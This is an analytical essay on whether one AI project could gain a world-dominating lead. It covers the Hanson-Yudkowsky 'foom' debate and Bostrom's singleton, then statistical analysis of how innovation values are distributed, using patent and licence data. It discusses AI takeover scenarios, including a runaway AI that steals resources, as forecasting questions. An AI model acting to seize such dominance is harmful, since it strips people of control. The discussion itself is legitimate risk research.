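# How large single innovations have been, and what that implies for one AI project gaining an overwhelming lead

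## The argument from past innovations

Some people who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence expect a single project to pull so far ahead that it could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that this is unlikely, mainly because of the history of technology. Most innovation has come in many small steps, so one team seldom finds a step so large that the others cannot catch up. Hanson sees no good reason to expect AI to be different. He made this argument most directly in a March 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

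Whether one AI project could gain an overwhelming lead affects what safety researchers should work on. Hanson says many of them try to design an AI system whose values will not drift as it grows. Such a design might be enough if one system ends up in charge. If many systems have similar abilities, getting all of them to adopt the design would also require strong global governance, which Hanson thinks would be hard to achieve any time soon.

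### Terms

Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by the research group AI Impacts, Hanson gave locomotives as an example of low lumpiness. He described from memory a chart of the speed or energy efficiency of the best locomotive from about 1800 onward. The line was a little uneven, but the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total rise.

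In a local takeoff, also called "foom", one AI project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources quickly becomes more capable than everyone else combined. In a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagined a machine that one person with ordinary tools can usually beat, but that can easily take over the world a few weeks later. If the whole economy speeds up together, the takeoff is not local.

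An overwhelming lead would let its holder dominate the world if it chose to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage". Humanity has such a lead over chimpanzees, while the maker of this year's best phone has a far smaller one over its competitors.

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. It serves as a starting estimate for a new case. If five in every hundred new drivers crash in their first year, an insurer who knows nothing else about a new driver starts from five percent. If the driver has also bought a sports car, the insurer could use sports-car owners as the reference class instead and start from a different number. The starting estimate for AI also depends on the reference class. Someone who compares AI with earlier software will start from a low rate of very large advances, much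 lower than if they had compared it with the arrival of the human mind.

### How the dispute developed

In 2008 Hanson shared his blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected a local takeoff, and late that year the two argued in a long series of posts about whether one was likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

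Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to keep using its tools to make better tools. It will sell a few minor patents, keep its main improvements to itself, and enter other industries only when its costs are low enough to dominate most of them. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools do sometimes improve one another in bursts, he wrote, but the bursts usually end quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

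Hanson then offered a real case, that of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools and went on to lead a skilled team that did it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It had the kind of head start in self-improving tools that might have carried a small group far past everyone else, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up among a large community of makers and users.

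Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the most important factors, which were recursivity (how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design) and how the gains accumulate. He thought they explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. By that reasoning, an AI that redesigns itself would have more in common with the brain than with Engelbart's laboratory. Engelbart is a single example chosen by Hanson, so it cannot settle which comparison is right.

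Although they reached different conclusions, Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted Hanson's list of factors that decide how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. The gap is wider with "lumpy design" (when quality depends on a few crucial choices), unequal resources, and earlier wins that make later wins easier. It is narrower when information leaks and when competitors share standards or depend on one another's products. At the origin of life, one form of life apparently eliminated every other. Hanson thought farming and industry left competitors less unequal mainly because information leaked more easily.

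The argument resumed in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought a takeoff would more likely take minutes to years than decades. Unless projects collaborated extensively beforehand, he expected one to gain a decisive strategic advantage and become a "singleton", a single power that rules the world. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias by asking how a small project could out-innovate everyone else put together.

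To gain an overwhelming lead, a project that starts small must keep growing much faster than the rest of the world, and Hanson complained that Bostrom never gave an argument for expecting this. If the project's capability grows at rate *g* and the rest of the world's at rate *w*, the ratio between them grows at *g* − *w*, however fast both are growing. A project that starts with a millionth of the world's capability has to double relative to everyone else about twenty times to draw level, or once every three and a half days to do it in ten weeks. AI that helps to write better AI will raise *g*, but if rivals have AI that is nearly as good, *w* rises nearly as much and the gap barely closes. The project can isolate itself so that nobody builds on its discoveries, but it would then give up revenue that would have helped it grow.

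Hanson also compared intelligence to industry. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging himself an industry. Industry in fact needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson thinks intelligence is similarly a collection of many separate mental skills. The analogy illustrates his view but doesn't independently support it, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom would deny that intelligence resembles industry in this respect. Hanson did allow that emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain in software, could produce a sudden gain. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so the last step to a working one could add a lot of capability at once.

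Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* summarizes the case in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson wrote that believers in a local takeoff must suppose that a very powerful set of ideas for AI design is waiting to be discovered, and that one team could find it first and keep it secret for long enough. He listed fifteen objections, including that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, that most economic progress does not come from basic research, and that in sixty years of AI the high-level design of a system had mattered only modestly to its performance. Muehlhauser rates Hanson among the best-informed critics of the idea, but he agreed with a reader who had looked up Hanson's citations and found that they did not present nearly as strong a picture as the text.

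In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Yudkowsky pointed out that it discarded all human knowledge of Go, quickly surpassed it, and did so without redesigning itself. He took this as strong evidence for his side. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that one big advance in AI should not much change anyone's estimate of how the sizes of AI advances are distributed, just as one big earthquake should not much change estimates of how earthquake sizes are distributed. Two in a row would be stronger evidence.

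That reply depends on how good the existing record is. Seismologists learn little from one more large earthquake because they have measured so many others, but nobody had measured AI advances as carefully. Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. Hanson proposed checking whether citations in machine learning are more concentrated on a few papers than citations in other fields, a test anyone could run immediately.

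In the same 2018 post, Hanson says a vast literature shows that usually "most of the value in innovation is found in many small innovations", and that computer science and AI have so far fitted this pattern. He concedes that some big innovations have mattered enormously, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

### The premises, and what would test them

The argument comes down to three premises:

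1. One project gains an overwhelming lead only by finding an advance far larger than those its rivals are finding.
2. Advances that large have been rare.
3. AI advances come in roughly the same sizes as advances in other fields.

If all three hold, an overwhelming lead for one AI project is unlikely. The argument cannot support a stronger conclusion, because it applies a past frequency to a new case.

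The word "only" makes the first premise stronger than Hanson needs, and probably stronger than he believes. In 2018 he called unusual lumpiness the main reason he understood for expecting local progress, which allows for other reasons, and his 2008 list names several. A project might get far ahead with ordinary-sized advances if it had much more money than its rivals, or if each success made the next one easier. The runaway AI he describes in *The Age of Em* steals resources as well as innovating. Histories of firms and countries that got far ahead of their competitors are the natural evidence here, provided they show whether the lead came from a single discovery or from money, secrecy and a long run of smaller successes.

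To test the claim that very large advances are rare, researchers need the sizes of individual innovations, including forgotten ones. Patent values, citation counts, production records from particular industries and long series of performance data can all supply such figures. The result depends heavily on what an innovation is compared with, since one can be far larger than any other in its field and still be tiny compared with the world economy. In *AI risk, again*, a post from March 2023, Hanson argues that innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy, and that this is why the economy has grown relatively steadily. He grants that the human, farming and industrial revolutions may each have come from a single underlying innovation, and calls them the three biggest in history. To outgrow the whole world, an AI project would need an innovation of about that size, or many smaller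 ones that nobody else can copy.

The chance of a very large innovation also depends on how many innovations are made. Suppose that one innovation in ten thousand is large enough to matter, and that building very capable AI takes five thousand innovations. If each is an independent draw, the chance that at least one is large enough is about 39 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a huge innovation can be fairly likely to turn up even when most innovations are small.

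A reader commenting on the 2018 Overcoming Bias post pointed out that many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and none of them alone produced any explosion. Together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons. Small steps in research can therefore lead to a sudden jump in results, and data on the size of research contributions can miss it.

Testing the third premise requires comparing AI directly with other fields on the same measure. Hanson treats similarity as the default. He told AI Impacts that AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, was certainly a lump, but one in line with the previous seventy years of computing. Big insights, he said, usually need many small complementary ones before they work, which smooths the pace of progress. He would give more weight to single innovations that greatly raised a system's performance, or to evidence for important architectural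 differences between human and other primate brains. Yudkowsky's point about recursivity also bears on this premise. If AI comes to improve itself in a way no earlier technology could, its past is a poor guide to the size of its later advances.

### What Hanson expects instead

Hanson still expects rapid change. In *AI risk, again* he writes that, if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a transition lasting roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries. After that it may double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years as it does now. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, but he doubts that one small venture would bring about the transition alone. Even in the three great revolutions, he argues, large parts of the relevant world began growing faster together.

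He does not call a local takeoff impossible either. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he told Hanania that the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world is below one percent. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he put it at "much less than one percent", partly because the scenario needs three rare conditions at once.

In 2019 Hanson thought that human-level AI was at least a century away. Someone can reject that forecast entirely and still accept that progress, whenever it comes, will be spread across many projects. The same goes for his claim in *Foom Update*, a May 2022 post, that the new large models were still far from displacing people in any substantial fraction of their tasks. That claim is out of date, since by 2025 AI agents were automating software tasks that take a programmer hours, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone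 Dies: One Year Closer*. The post also observed that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which does bear on local takeoff. But Hanson called this weak evidence, and it describes one moment in a fast-moving field.

Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the same models. He said that events had favored his side even more than the position he argued in 2008, because simple designs became so general with little more than extra computing power. He also conceded that AI might therefore spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence, a possibility he had not stressed before.

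The editor's introduction to Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, describes belief in a fast takeoff as widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on safety, though Naam himself is a sceptic. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is closer to Hanson's position in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no milestone inside a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. His claim is about jobs, however, and could be true even if one laboratory were far ahead of all the others.

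## When one innovation outweighs the rest

Inventions differ enormously in value, but this doesn't imply that a single one can outweigh all the others. Suppose a field produces 1,000 innovations, of which 100 are worth $100 million each and 900 are worth $1 million each. The top tenth account for 92 percent of the total value, but each is worth less than 1 percent of it. A project that found one of the $100 million innovations would still need dozens more to match the combined value of everyone else's.

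Hanson's argument can therefore hold even if innovations vary greatly in size, as long as the largest one is small relative to the total. Whether it is small depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly innovations become rarer as they get larger.

### The lognormal and the Pareto

Research on the value of inventions often uses two curves. The first is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. This happens when value is the product of many independent factors, such as technical merit, market size and timing, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve. The spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm, written σ. If σ is 2, an innovation one standard deviation above the median is worth about 7 times the median, and one two standard deviations above is worth about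 55 times the median.

In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an innovation *X* is worth more than *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^*a*

where *m* is the smallest possible value and *a* is the tail index. Each doubling of size divides the number of innovations above it by 2^*a*. That means dividing by 8 if the index is 3, by about 2.8 if it is 1.5, and by only about 1.6 if it is 0.7. The physicist Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, proves that no other kind of distribution keeps the same shape at every scale. (Newman's exponent is one higher than the tail index used here, so an exponent of 2.5 means an index of 1.5.) In a lognormal distribution each further doubling removes a larger proportion of what is left, so far enough out its tail falls faster than that of any Pareto.

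*The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2004) estimates an index of 3 to 5 for patent citations and around 0.7 for financial returns. An index of 3 has very different consequences from an index of 0.7.

### The share of the top tenth

A Pareto distribution with an index *a* above 1 has a finite mean of *am*/(*a* − 1). We can then work out the share of total value held by the top fraction *p* in three steps.

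1. The top fraction *p* begins at the size *h* where (*m*/*h*)^*a* = *p*, so *h* = *m* × *p*^(−1/*a*).
2. The innovations above *h* follow a Pareto distribution with the same index and *h* as its smallest value, so their mean is *ah*/(*a* − 1).
3. Their share is their number times their mean, divided by the overall mean. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves *p* × *h*/*m*, or *p*^(1 − 1/*a*).

With an index of 3, the top 10 percent of innovations account for 0.1^(2/3) of the value, or about 22 percent. With an index of 1.5, they account for 0.1^(1/3), or about 46 percent. Their share exceeds half only if the index is below about 1.43. Above that threshold, Hanson's statement that most of the value is in the many small innovations is true if "small" means everything outside the top 10 percent.

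### The share of the largest

The probability that 10,000 innovations all fall below a size *x* is (1 − (*m*/*x*)^*a*)^10,000. Setting this equal to one half gives the median size of the largest innovation, which is about *m* × 14,400^(1/*a*). With an index of 3, the largest is about 24 times the size of the smallest, and all 10,000 together are worth about 15,000 times the smallest, so the largest makes up about 0.2 percent of the total. With an index of 1.5, the largest is about 590 times the size of the smallest and makes up about 2 percent of the total.

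The largest of the 10,000 innovations is occasionally far bigger than its median size, which raises the average. By Newman's formula, its average size is a little over 4 percent of the expected total when the index is 1.5, twice the median figure. The table shows how often the largest innovation is worth more than the other 9,999 combined.

| Distribution of value | Share of top 10% | Typical share of the largest of 10,000 | Chance that the largest outweighs all the others |
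|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, index 3 | 22% | 0.2% | about 3 in a billion |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 46% | 2% | about 1 in 500 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 76% | 3% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Pareto, index 0.7 | about 98% | about 40% | about 37% |

The top tenth holds a far larger share of the total in the table's lognormal than in its Pareto with an index of 1.5, but the lognormal's largest member is only about one-twentieth as likely to outweigh all the others combined. We can therefore infer very little about the chance of one invention outweighing the rest from the fact that the top tenth of inventions holds three quarters of the value.

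The largest innovation's share also depends on how many innovations there are. With an index of 1.5, the largest of 100 typically accounts for about 10 percent of the total, compared with 2 percent for the largest of 10,000. If very capable AI depended on only a hundred or so advances, one of them could make up a sizeable share even without an extreme tail. If intelligence is a collection of very many separate skills, as Hanson describes it, the largest share would be smaller.

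### When the mean is infinite

As the index falls towards 1, the mean *am*/(*a* − 1) grows without limit, and at 1 or below it is infinite. Any actual set of innovations still has a finite average, but Newman explains that it is a poor guide to the average of another set, because it depends so heavily on the few largest values. The average also keeps rising as more innovations are added. In *Economy of scales in R&D with block-busters*, the physicist Sornette derives that the typical total grows as the number of innovations raised to the power 1/*a*. With an index of 0.7, ten times as many innovations are typically worth about 27 times as much.

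Sornette concluded that when two drug companies merge, the merged company is more likely than either one alone to earn any given amount per drug. It owns the same drugs the two companies owned separately, but it is more likely to own a blockbuster than either was. The same arithmetic would favour a large AI project over a small one. Sornette's model leaves out spillovers between companies and any effect of size on how well research is done, both of which could matter a lot.

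In this range, the largest innovation keeps a substantial share of the total no matter how many others there are. Darling's *The influence of the maximum term* (1952) studied how much the largest of many random values contributes to their sum. Nguyen's *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (2018) sets out the later results. O'Brien proved in 1980 that the largest value's share shrinks to zero if and only if the mean is finite. Bingham and Teugels proved in 1981 that, for an index *a* between 0 and 1, the average ratio of the sum to the largest value tends to 1/(1 − *a*).

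The formula is easier to understand if we count down from the largest innovation. In a large collection, the average number of others worth more than a fraction *t* of the largest is *t*^(−*a*) − 1. The values of all the others therefore add up, on average, to *a*/(1 − *a*) times the largest, and including the largest brings the total to 1/(1 − *a*) times the largest. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of innovations, because enlarging the collection raises the largest value as fast as the total.

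With an index of 0.7, the largest item holds about 45 percent of the sum on average, according to Nguyen's formula for the limiting distribution. The sum is on average 3.3 times the largest item, but the reciprocal of that ratio, 30 percent, is only a lower bound on the average share, because the average of a reciprocal is higher than the reciprocal of the average. For an index of 2/3, the average share is close to a half. Sornette gives the largest product's share as exactly one third, apparently because he took the reciprocal of the average ratio. An earlier paper by Sornette and Zajdenweber, *Economic returns of research*, put the share at about a fifth.

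With a finite number of innovations, the largest one's share of the total changes gradually as the index passes 1. At an index of 1.1, the mean is finite, but the largest of 10,000 innovations still typically accounts for about a tenth of the total. All these results assume that innovations are independent draws from one distribution, which is a strong assumption when inventions build on one another.

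### Why the tail is hard to measure

So a great deal depends on whether the index is nearer 0.7 or 1.5, and only the largest innovations provide much information about that. The usual way to estimate the index, the Hill estimator, uses only the *k* largest values in the data. It takes the logarithm of each one's ratio to the smallest of the *k*, averages the logarithms, and takes the reciprocal, so an average of 1.43 gives an index of 0.7.

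*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes a rule of thumb for choosing *k*, which is to use the top 1 to 5 percent of the data and look for a range of *k* over which the estimate stays steady. The estimate settles at about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, but it never settles for AT&T's share price.

Even when the tail is Pareto, the standard error of the estimated index is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of cases in the tail. Twenty cases give an error of over 20 percent, and Sornette and Zajdenweber quote about 25 percent for their sets of twenty films, which stood in for research returns. If the best estimate is 1.0, the true index could easily be 0.8 or 1.2, and the data cannot show whether the largest innovation will go on dominating as more arrive. Getting the error down to 5 percent takes about 400 cases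 from the tail, which means valuing 8,000 innovations if the tail is the top 5 percent.

A larger difficulty is that the tail may not be Pareto at all. A lognormal with σ = 2, for example, falls off about as fast as a Pareto with an index of 1.7 around the size that one innovation in a thousand exceeds, and a few hundred data points would not reliably separate the two. Yet the size that one in a billion exceeds is about 340 times the one-in-a-thousand size under the lognormal and more than 3,000 times under the Pareto. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) includes a general warning that curves fitting the observed data equally well can disagree enormously about rare events beyond it, and the disputed cases in the argument about AI are such events.

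Pooling data can also create a false Pareto tail. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) examines how far people travel, which earlier studies had described with a power law. It compared the longest trips of 1,537 individuals with samples of the same size drawn from the whole population. The test rejected a Pareto tail for 53 percent of the individuals but only 17 percent of the pooled samples. Mixing many lognormals with different spreads had produced what looked like a Pareto tail. A dataset that combines patents from drugs, software and machine tools could show a false Pareto tail for the same reason, although the travel study cannot show that any patent dataset does.

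Small samples also tend to understate how concentrated value is. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.1, where the top 1 percent hold 66 percent of the total. In samples of 1,000, the top 1 percent held 41 percent on average, and even in samples of 100 million they held only 61 percent. Most samples miss the huge values that account for much of the total. This bias is severe near an index of 1 and weak near 2.

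Taleb and Douady add that uncertainty about the index raises the expected share of the top group. If the index is exactly 1.5, the top 1 percent hold 22 percent. If it is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, they hold 46 percent in one case and 13 percent in the other, which averages 30 percent. A base rate for AI drawn from past innovation should therefore average over the plausible indices, which makes it somewhat less favourable to Hanson than one based on the single best estimate.

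### Ceilings

No innovation can be worth an infinite amount, so the true mean value of innovations cannot be infinite. War deaths are also limited, since no war can kill more people than are alive. Yet *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), which covers 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, finds a tail so heavy that the mean at first appears infinite. For such cases, Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose using a logarithm to rescale the data so that the upper limit becomes infinite, fitting the tail on that scale, and converting back to get a finite mean.

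A ceiling on the value of innovations matters more the closer the largest ones come to it. Suppose that innovations have an index of 0.7, that the smallest is worth $100,000, and that none can be worth more than $100 trillion. The largest of 10,000 is typically worth about $87 billion. That is so far below the ceiling that the ceiling has almost no effect, and the largest still holds around 40 percent of the total value. It would take about two million innovations for us to expect one to reach the ceiling. Among 20 million, the largest would hold about 4 percent of the total.

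Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models on similar grounds, arguing that they often describe the available data best. They warn that cutting off the tail can give results that depend on where the cut is made. For AI, the ceiling on the value of a single advance is disputed. It is low if an advance can at most improve a product, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom think an advance in AI could be worth control of the world.

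### Adding and multiplying

The analysis so far treats total progress as a sum. That is reasonable for the profits of separate products, but it can badly mislead when each advance multiplies what came before. Suppose five successive innovations each double a machine's output, taking it from 1 unit to 32. The last one adds 16 of the 31 units gained, more than the other four combined, even though all five made the same proportional improvement.

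Taking logarithms removes this effect by turning multiplication into addition, and it can also remove a heavy tail. If each innovation multiplies performance by a Pareto-distributed factor of at least 1, the logarithms of those factors follow an exponential distribution, a relation Newman uses to explain how some power laws arise. An exponential distribution has a thin tail, so the largest of 10,000 such innovations typically supplies only about 0.1 percent of the total growth measured in logarithms, for any tail index, including 0.7.

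That result depends on the factors being Pareto. Most real improvements are small percentages, and the logarithm of a small percentage gain is almost the same as the gain, so if the percentages have a heavy tail, their logarithms keep much of it. Sornette and Zajdenweber model a national economy this way. Each year the country spends a fixed fraction of its output on research and gets a Pareto-distributed return, which multiplies its output. In their simulated century, the economy shrinks slightly in most years, and a few lucky discoveries supply most of the growth. Sornette and Zajdenweber treat the logarithm of each year's factor as equal to the percentage gain, which exaggerates the very best years. If research multiplied output by six in one year, they would count that as growth of 5, although the logarithm is only 1.8.

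An AI project's lead is a ratio between its abilities and everyone else's, which is a reason to measure advances in capability on a logarithmic scale. The money that inventions earn is additive, so a linear scale suits it better. The choice of scale affects the measured size of improvements even for Hanson's locomotives. An increase in top speed from 50 to 100 miles an hour is five times as large as one from 10 to 20 on a linear scale, but the same size on a logarithmic one.

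## What patents and licences show about the value of inventions

Patent records are useful for estimating the value of individual inventions because they include the forgotten ones. They also allow values to be estimated in money, so they can be added up. Few patents are ever sold, so economists have inferred their value from the fees that owners pay to keep them in force, owners' own estimates, licence income and share prices.

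### Renewal fees

In many countries a patent lapses unless its owner pays a fee every year, and the fee usually rises as the patent ages. An owner who stops paying in the eighth year evidently thought the patent was worth less than the eighth fee. The proportion of patents that lapse at each age is therefore evidence of how their values are distributed.

Pakes (1986), in *Patents as Options*, applied this idea to about 2.5 million French, British and German patents from the 1950s to the 1970s. Owners often apply for a patent before they know what the invention is good for, so he treated each renewal as buying an option. The value of a patent at age *a* is

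V(*a*) = max{0, *r* + *β*E[V(*a* + 1)] − *c*}

where *r* is what the patent earns this year, *c* is the fee, and *β*E[V(*a* + 1)] is the discounted value the owner expects the patent to have next year. It can make sense to pay a fee larger than this year's earnings, because a profitable use may still turn up. Pakes set *β* at 0.9 and searched for the other parameters that best reproduced the actual lapse rates. In his estimates, just under a fifth of French owners found a better use for their invention in the first year, and almost none did after the fifth.

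Pakes then simulated 20,000 patents for each country. The top 10 percent accounted for 69 percent of the total value in France, 56 percent in the United Kingdom and 47 percent in Germany. He put little weight on the British estimates because he had no British data for the early years, when owners learn most about what their patents are worth. The German figures cover only patents that had passed a strict examination, which removed many of the weakest.

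No single patent accounted for much of the total value in these simulations, which would support Hanson's view. The most valuable French patent was worth about $260,000, or 0.2 percent of the French total, and the most valuable German one made up about 0.1 percent of the German total.

But renewal fees contain almost no information about the value of the best patents. Owners of a $100,000 patent and a $100 million patent both keep paying until expiry, so their renewal records look the same. The estimated values of the best patents therefore come from the mathematical form of the model, and Pakes warned that it was hard to tell how far his results depended on such choices. Renewals also measure the value of legal protection, which can be much less than the value of the invention. A company that can keep a process secret has little reason to pay for a patent on it, however profitable the process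 is.

Deng (2005), in *Renewal Study of European Patents*, estimated values for the same three countries from European Patent Office records, but also allowed for the risk of infringement. The values were again highly unequal, but this method, too, cannot show how much the most valuable patents are worth.

### Surveys, licences and share prices

The economists Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff surveyed the owners of German patents applied for in 1977 and kept in force until 1995, which cost DM 16,075 in fees per patent. They asked what minimum price the owners would have accepted for each patent had they known how profitable it would turn out to be. Owners chose one of five brackets, from under DM 40,000 to over DM 5 million. Interviews gave more detail on the most valuable patents, one of which was worth about a billion marks.

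The survey therefore gives values for the most valuable patents, which renewal fees do not. But it relies on owners' judgement and leaves out every patent whose owner let it lapse early. *Inventors and invention processes in Europe* (Giuri, Mariani and colleagues, 2007) describes a later survey of 9,017 patents granted between 1993 and 1997, whether or not they would run to full term.

Licence income is useful evidence of an invention's value because somebody actually paid it. But it omits the licensee's own profit and every invention that nobody licensed, and a few years of royalty data may include one invention's peak but end before another has earned anything. The share price of a young technology company reflects more of the eventual payoff, but also the company's management, marketing and later products.

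*Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) brought together eight datasets of these kinds. The main result, given in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000), is that the top 10 percent took between 48 and 93 percent of the returns. The table shows the figures from the first paper, with the number of cases behind each tail index in brackets.

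| Data | Cases | Share of top 10% | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents, owners' estimates | 772 | 88% | 0.87 (81) |
| US-origin patents, owners' estimates | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 (63) |
| Harvard licences, 1977–95 | 118 | 84% | 0.71 (30) |
| Licences of six US universities, 1991–94 | 350–466 a year | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 (153–233) |
| Start-ups, Venture Economics | 383 | 62% | 0.97 (136) |
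| Start-ups, Horsley Keogh | 670 | 59% | 0.90 (285) |
| Companies floated in 1983–86 | 110 | 62% | 0.82 (13) |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 (23) |
| New drugs, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 (17) |

The top tenth accounted for more than half of the returns in every group except the drugs of the early 1980s. If "small" means everything outside the top tenth, these data contradict Hanson's statement that most of the value is in the many small innovations.

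Scherer and colleagues followed a hypothetical $1,000 invested in each of the 110 floated companies. By the end of 1995 the investments were worth $534,580, with Adobe accounting for 15 percent and the three best companies, including Adobe, for 39 percent. The original search had missed Microsoft, which would have made up 20 percent of the total had it been included. With only about a hundred companies, though, a share that large is not surprising even if the distribution's tail is only moderately heavy.

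### Lognormal or Pareto

Every tail index in the table is below 1 except the two for drugs, which rest on too few cases to rule out an index of 1. If the true index is below 1, the largest innovation keeps a substantial share of the total however many others there are, which would be strong evidence against "mostly small innovations". As early as 1965, Scherer warned that the distribution of patent values might not have a finite variance, as Trajtenberg recalled in *A Penny for Your Quotes* (1990).

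Scherer's later work favoured a lognormal distribution over a Pareto. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, found that university royalties, drug profits and returns on start-ups were closer to a lognormal than to a Pareto. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, fitted a Pareto, a lognormal and the more flexible Singh-Maddala distribution to the German survey values, and the lognormal fitted best. Under a lognormal, the largest innovation's share of total value shrinks as more innovations are added.

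Silverberg and Verspagen reached a different conclusion by concentrating on the largest values. They used licence revenues from Harvard, surveys of patent owners in the Netherlands and the UK, and patent citations from the European Patent Office, its US counterpart, and Trajtenberg's small collection on CT scanners. For citations and licence revenues, they applied the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the top values, and used a statistical procedure to choose where the tail begins. The survey values were grouped into ranges, so they analysed them with a maximum-likelihood method for grouped data.

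They agreed that the distributions as a whole look lognormal, but argued that the tails are heavier than a lognormal's. The published version of their paper (2007) gives a tail index of about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns, compared with about 0.7 in their 2004 draft. Both versions give 3 to 5 for citations.

Much of the disagreement is about where the tail starts. Sanditov (2005), in *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories*, notes that Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel started it at DM 23,000, and that Silverberg and Verspagen found that a Pareto distribution fits better once the starting point is set correctly. DM 23,000 is a very low threshold for patents that each cost DM 16,075 in fees, so the test by Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel probably covered much more than the extreme values. Sornette (2007), in *Nurturing Breakthroughs*, reports that a test on a whole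 sample of about 800 valuable patents strongly rejects a Pareto distribution. He calls the shape of the extreme tail a "delicate statistical problem".

An index below 1 is also weak evidence for a Pareto, because a lognormal can produce one. The top tenth of the German patents held 88 percent of the value, and a lognormal with that share has a σ of about 2.5. Applying the Hill formula to the top tenth of that lognormal gives an index of 0.86, close to the 0.87 that Scherer and colleagues measured by fitting a straight line to their 81 German patents. The lognormal's index rises to about 1.2 for the top 1 percent and 1.5 for the top 0.1 percent, while a Pareto's would stay at 0.87. But 772 patents include fewer than eight in the top 1 percent, which is too few to distinguish the two reliably.

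The low figures for the six universities have a similar weakness, since their "tail" was roughly the top half of all licences. The low figure for the US-origin patents is harder to dismiss. A lognormal distribution with the same top-tenth share would give an index of about 0.7 over the range Scherer and colleagues used, but they measured 0.43.

An index of around 0.7 would not be unique to inventions. Chen and Wang list estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber attacks and from nuclear accidents. They also caution that the Hill method can mislead when the tail is not close to a perfect power law, as when it is lognormal.

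When there are many inventions, the largest one's share of the total value depends heavily on the choice of curve. If values follow a lognormal with a σ of 2.5, the largest of 10,000 typically makes up about 6 percent of the total, and the largest of a million less than 1 percent. If they follow a Pareto with an index of 0.7, the largest typically makes up about 40 percent in both cases. A lognormal fits the evidence at least as well as a Pareto over most of the range, but there is too little evidence on the most valuable inventions to decide between them. A base rate for AI should therefore give some weight to each.

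The tail index is 3.5 for citations but 0.7 for returns. If a patent's value were proportional to its citations raised to some power *k*, the tail index for value would be the index for citations divided by *k*. Getting from 3.5 to 0.7 would require a *k* of 5, and a patent with twice the citations would be worth 32 times as much. The real relationship is much too noisy for such a formula, but citations clearly understate the differences in monetary value among the top patents. They may be closer to a measure of technical importance, which is what Hanson's argument is mostly about.

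Even citation counts may exaggerate the size of the original advance. In Sanditov's model, the more citations a patent already has, the more likely it is to receive the next one, so patents that start out equal can end up with very different counts. The model fits both American and European citation data well.

### From profit to technical progress

An invention's profit depends on how many people want it as well as how good it is. If two drugs work equally well but one treats a disease a thousand times more common, that drug could earn a thousand times as much without being a larger medical advance. Inventions might therefore differ much less in technical quality than in profit.

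Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies tested whether the ordinary risks of research could explain the inequality if every firm had the same potential profit. They used success rates that the economist Edwin Mansfield and his students had collected at 16 companies. On average, 57 percent of projects met their technical goals, 65 percent of those reached the market, and 74 percent of those earned an adequate return. They simulated 156 firms, multiplying the same potential profit for each by three random draws with those averages. The top tenth of firms earned only 24 percent of the profits, a far smaller share than in any real dataset. More elaborate simulations also suggested that potential profits must be very unequal.

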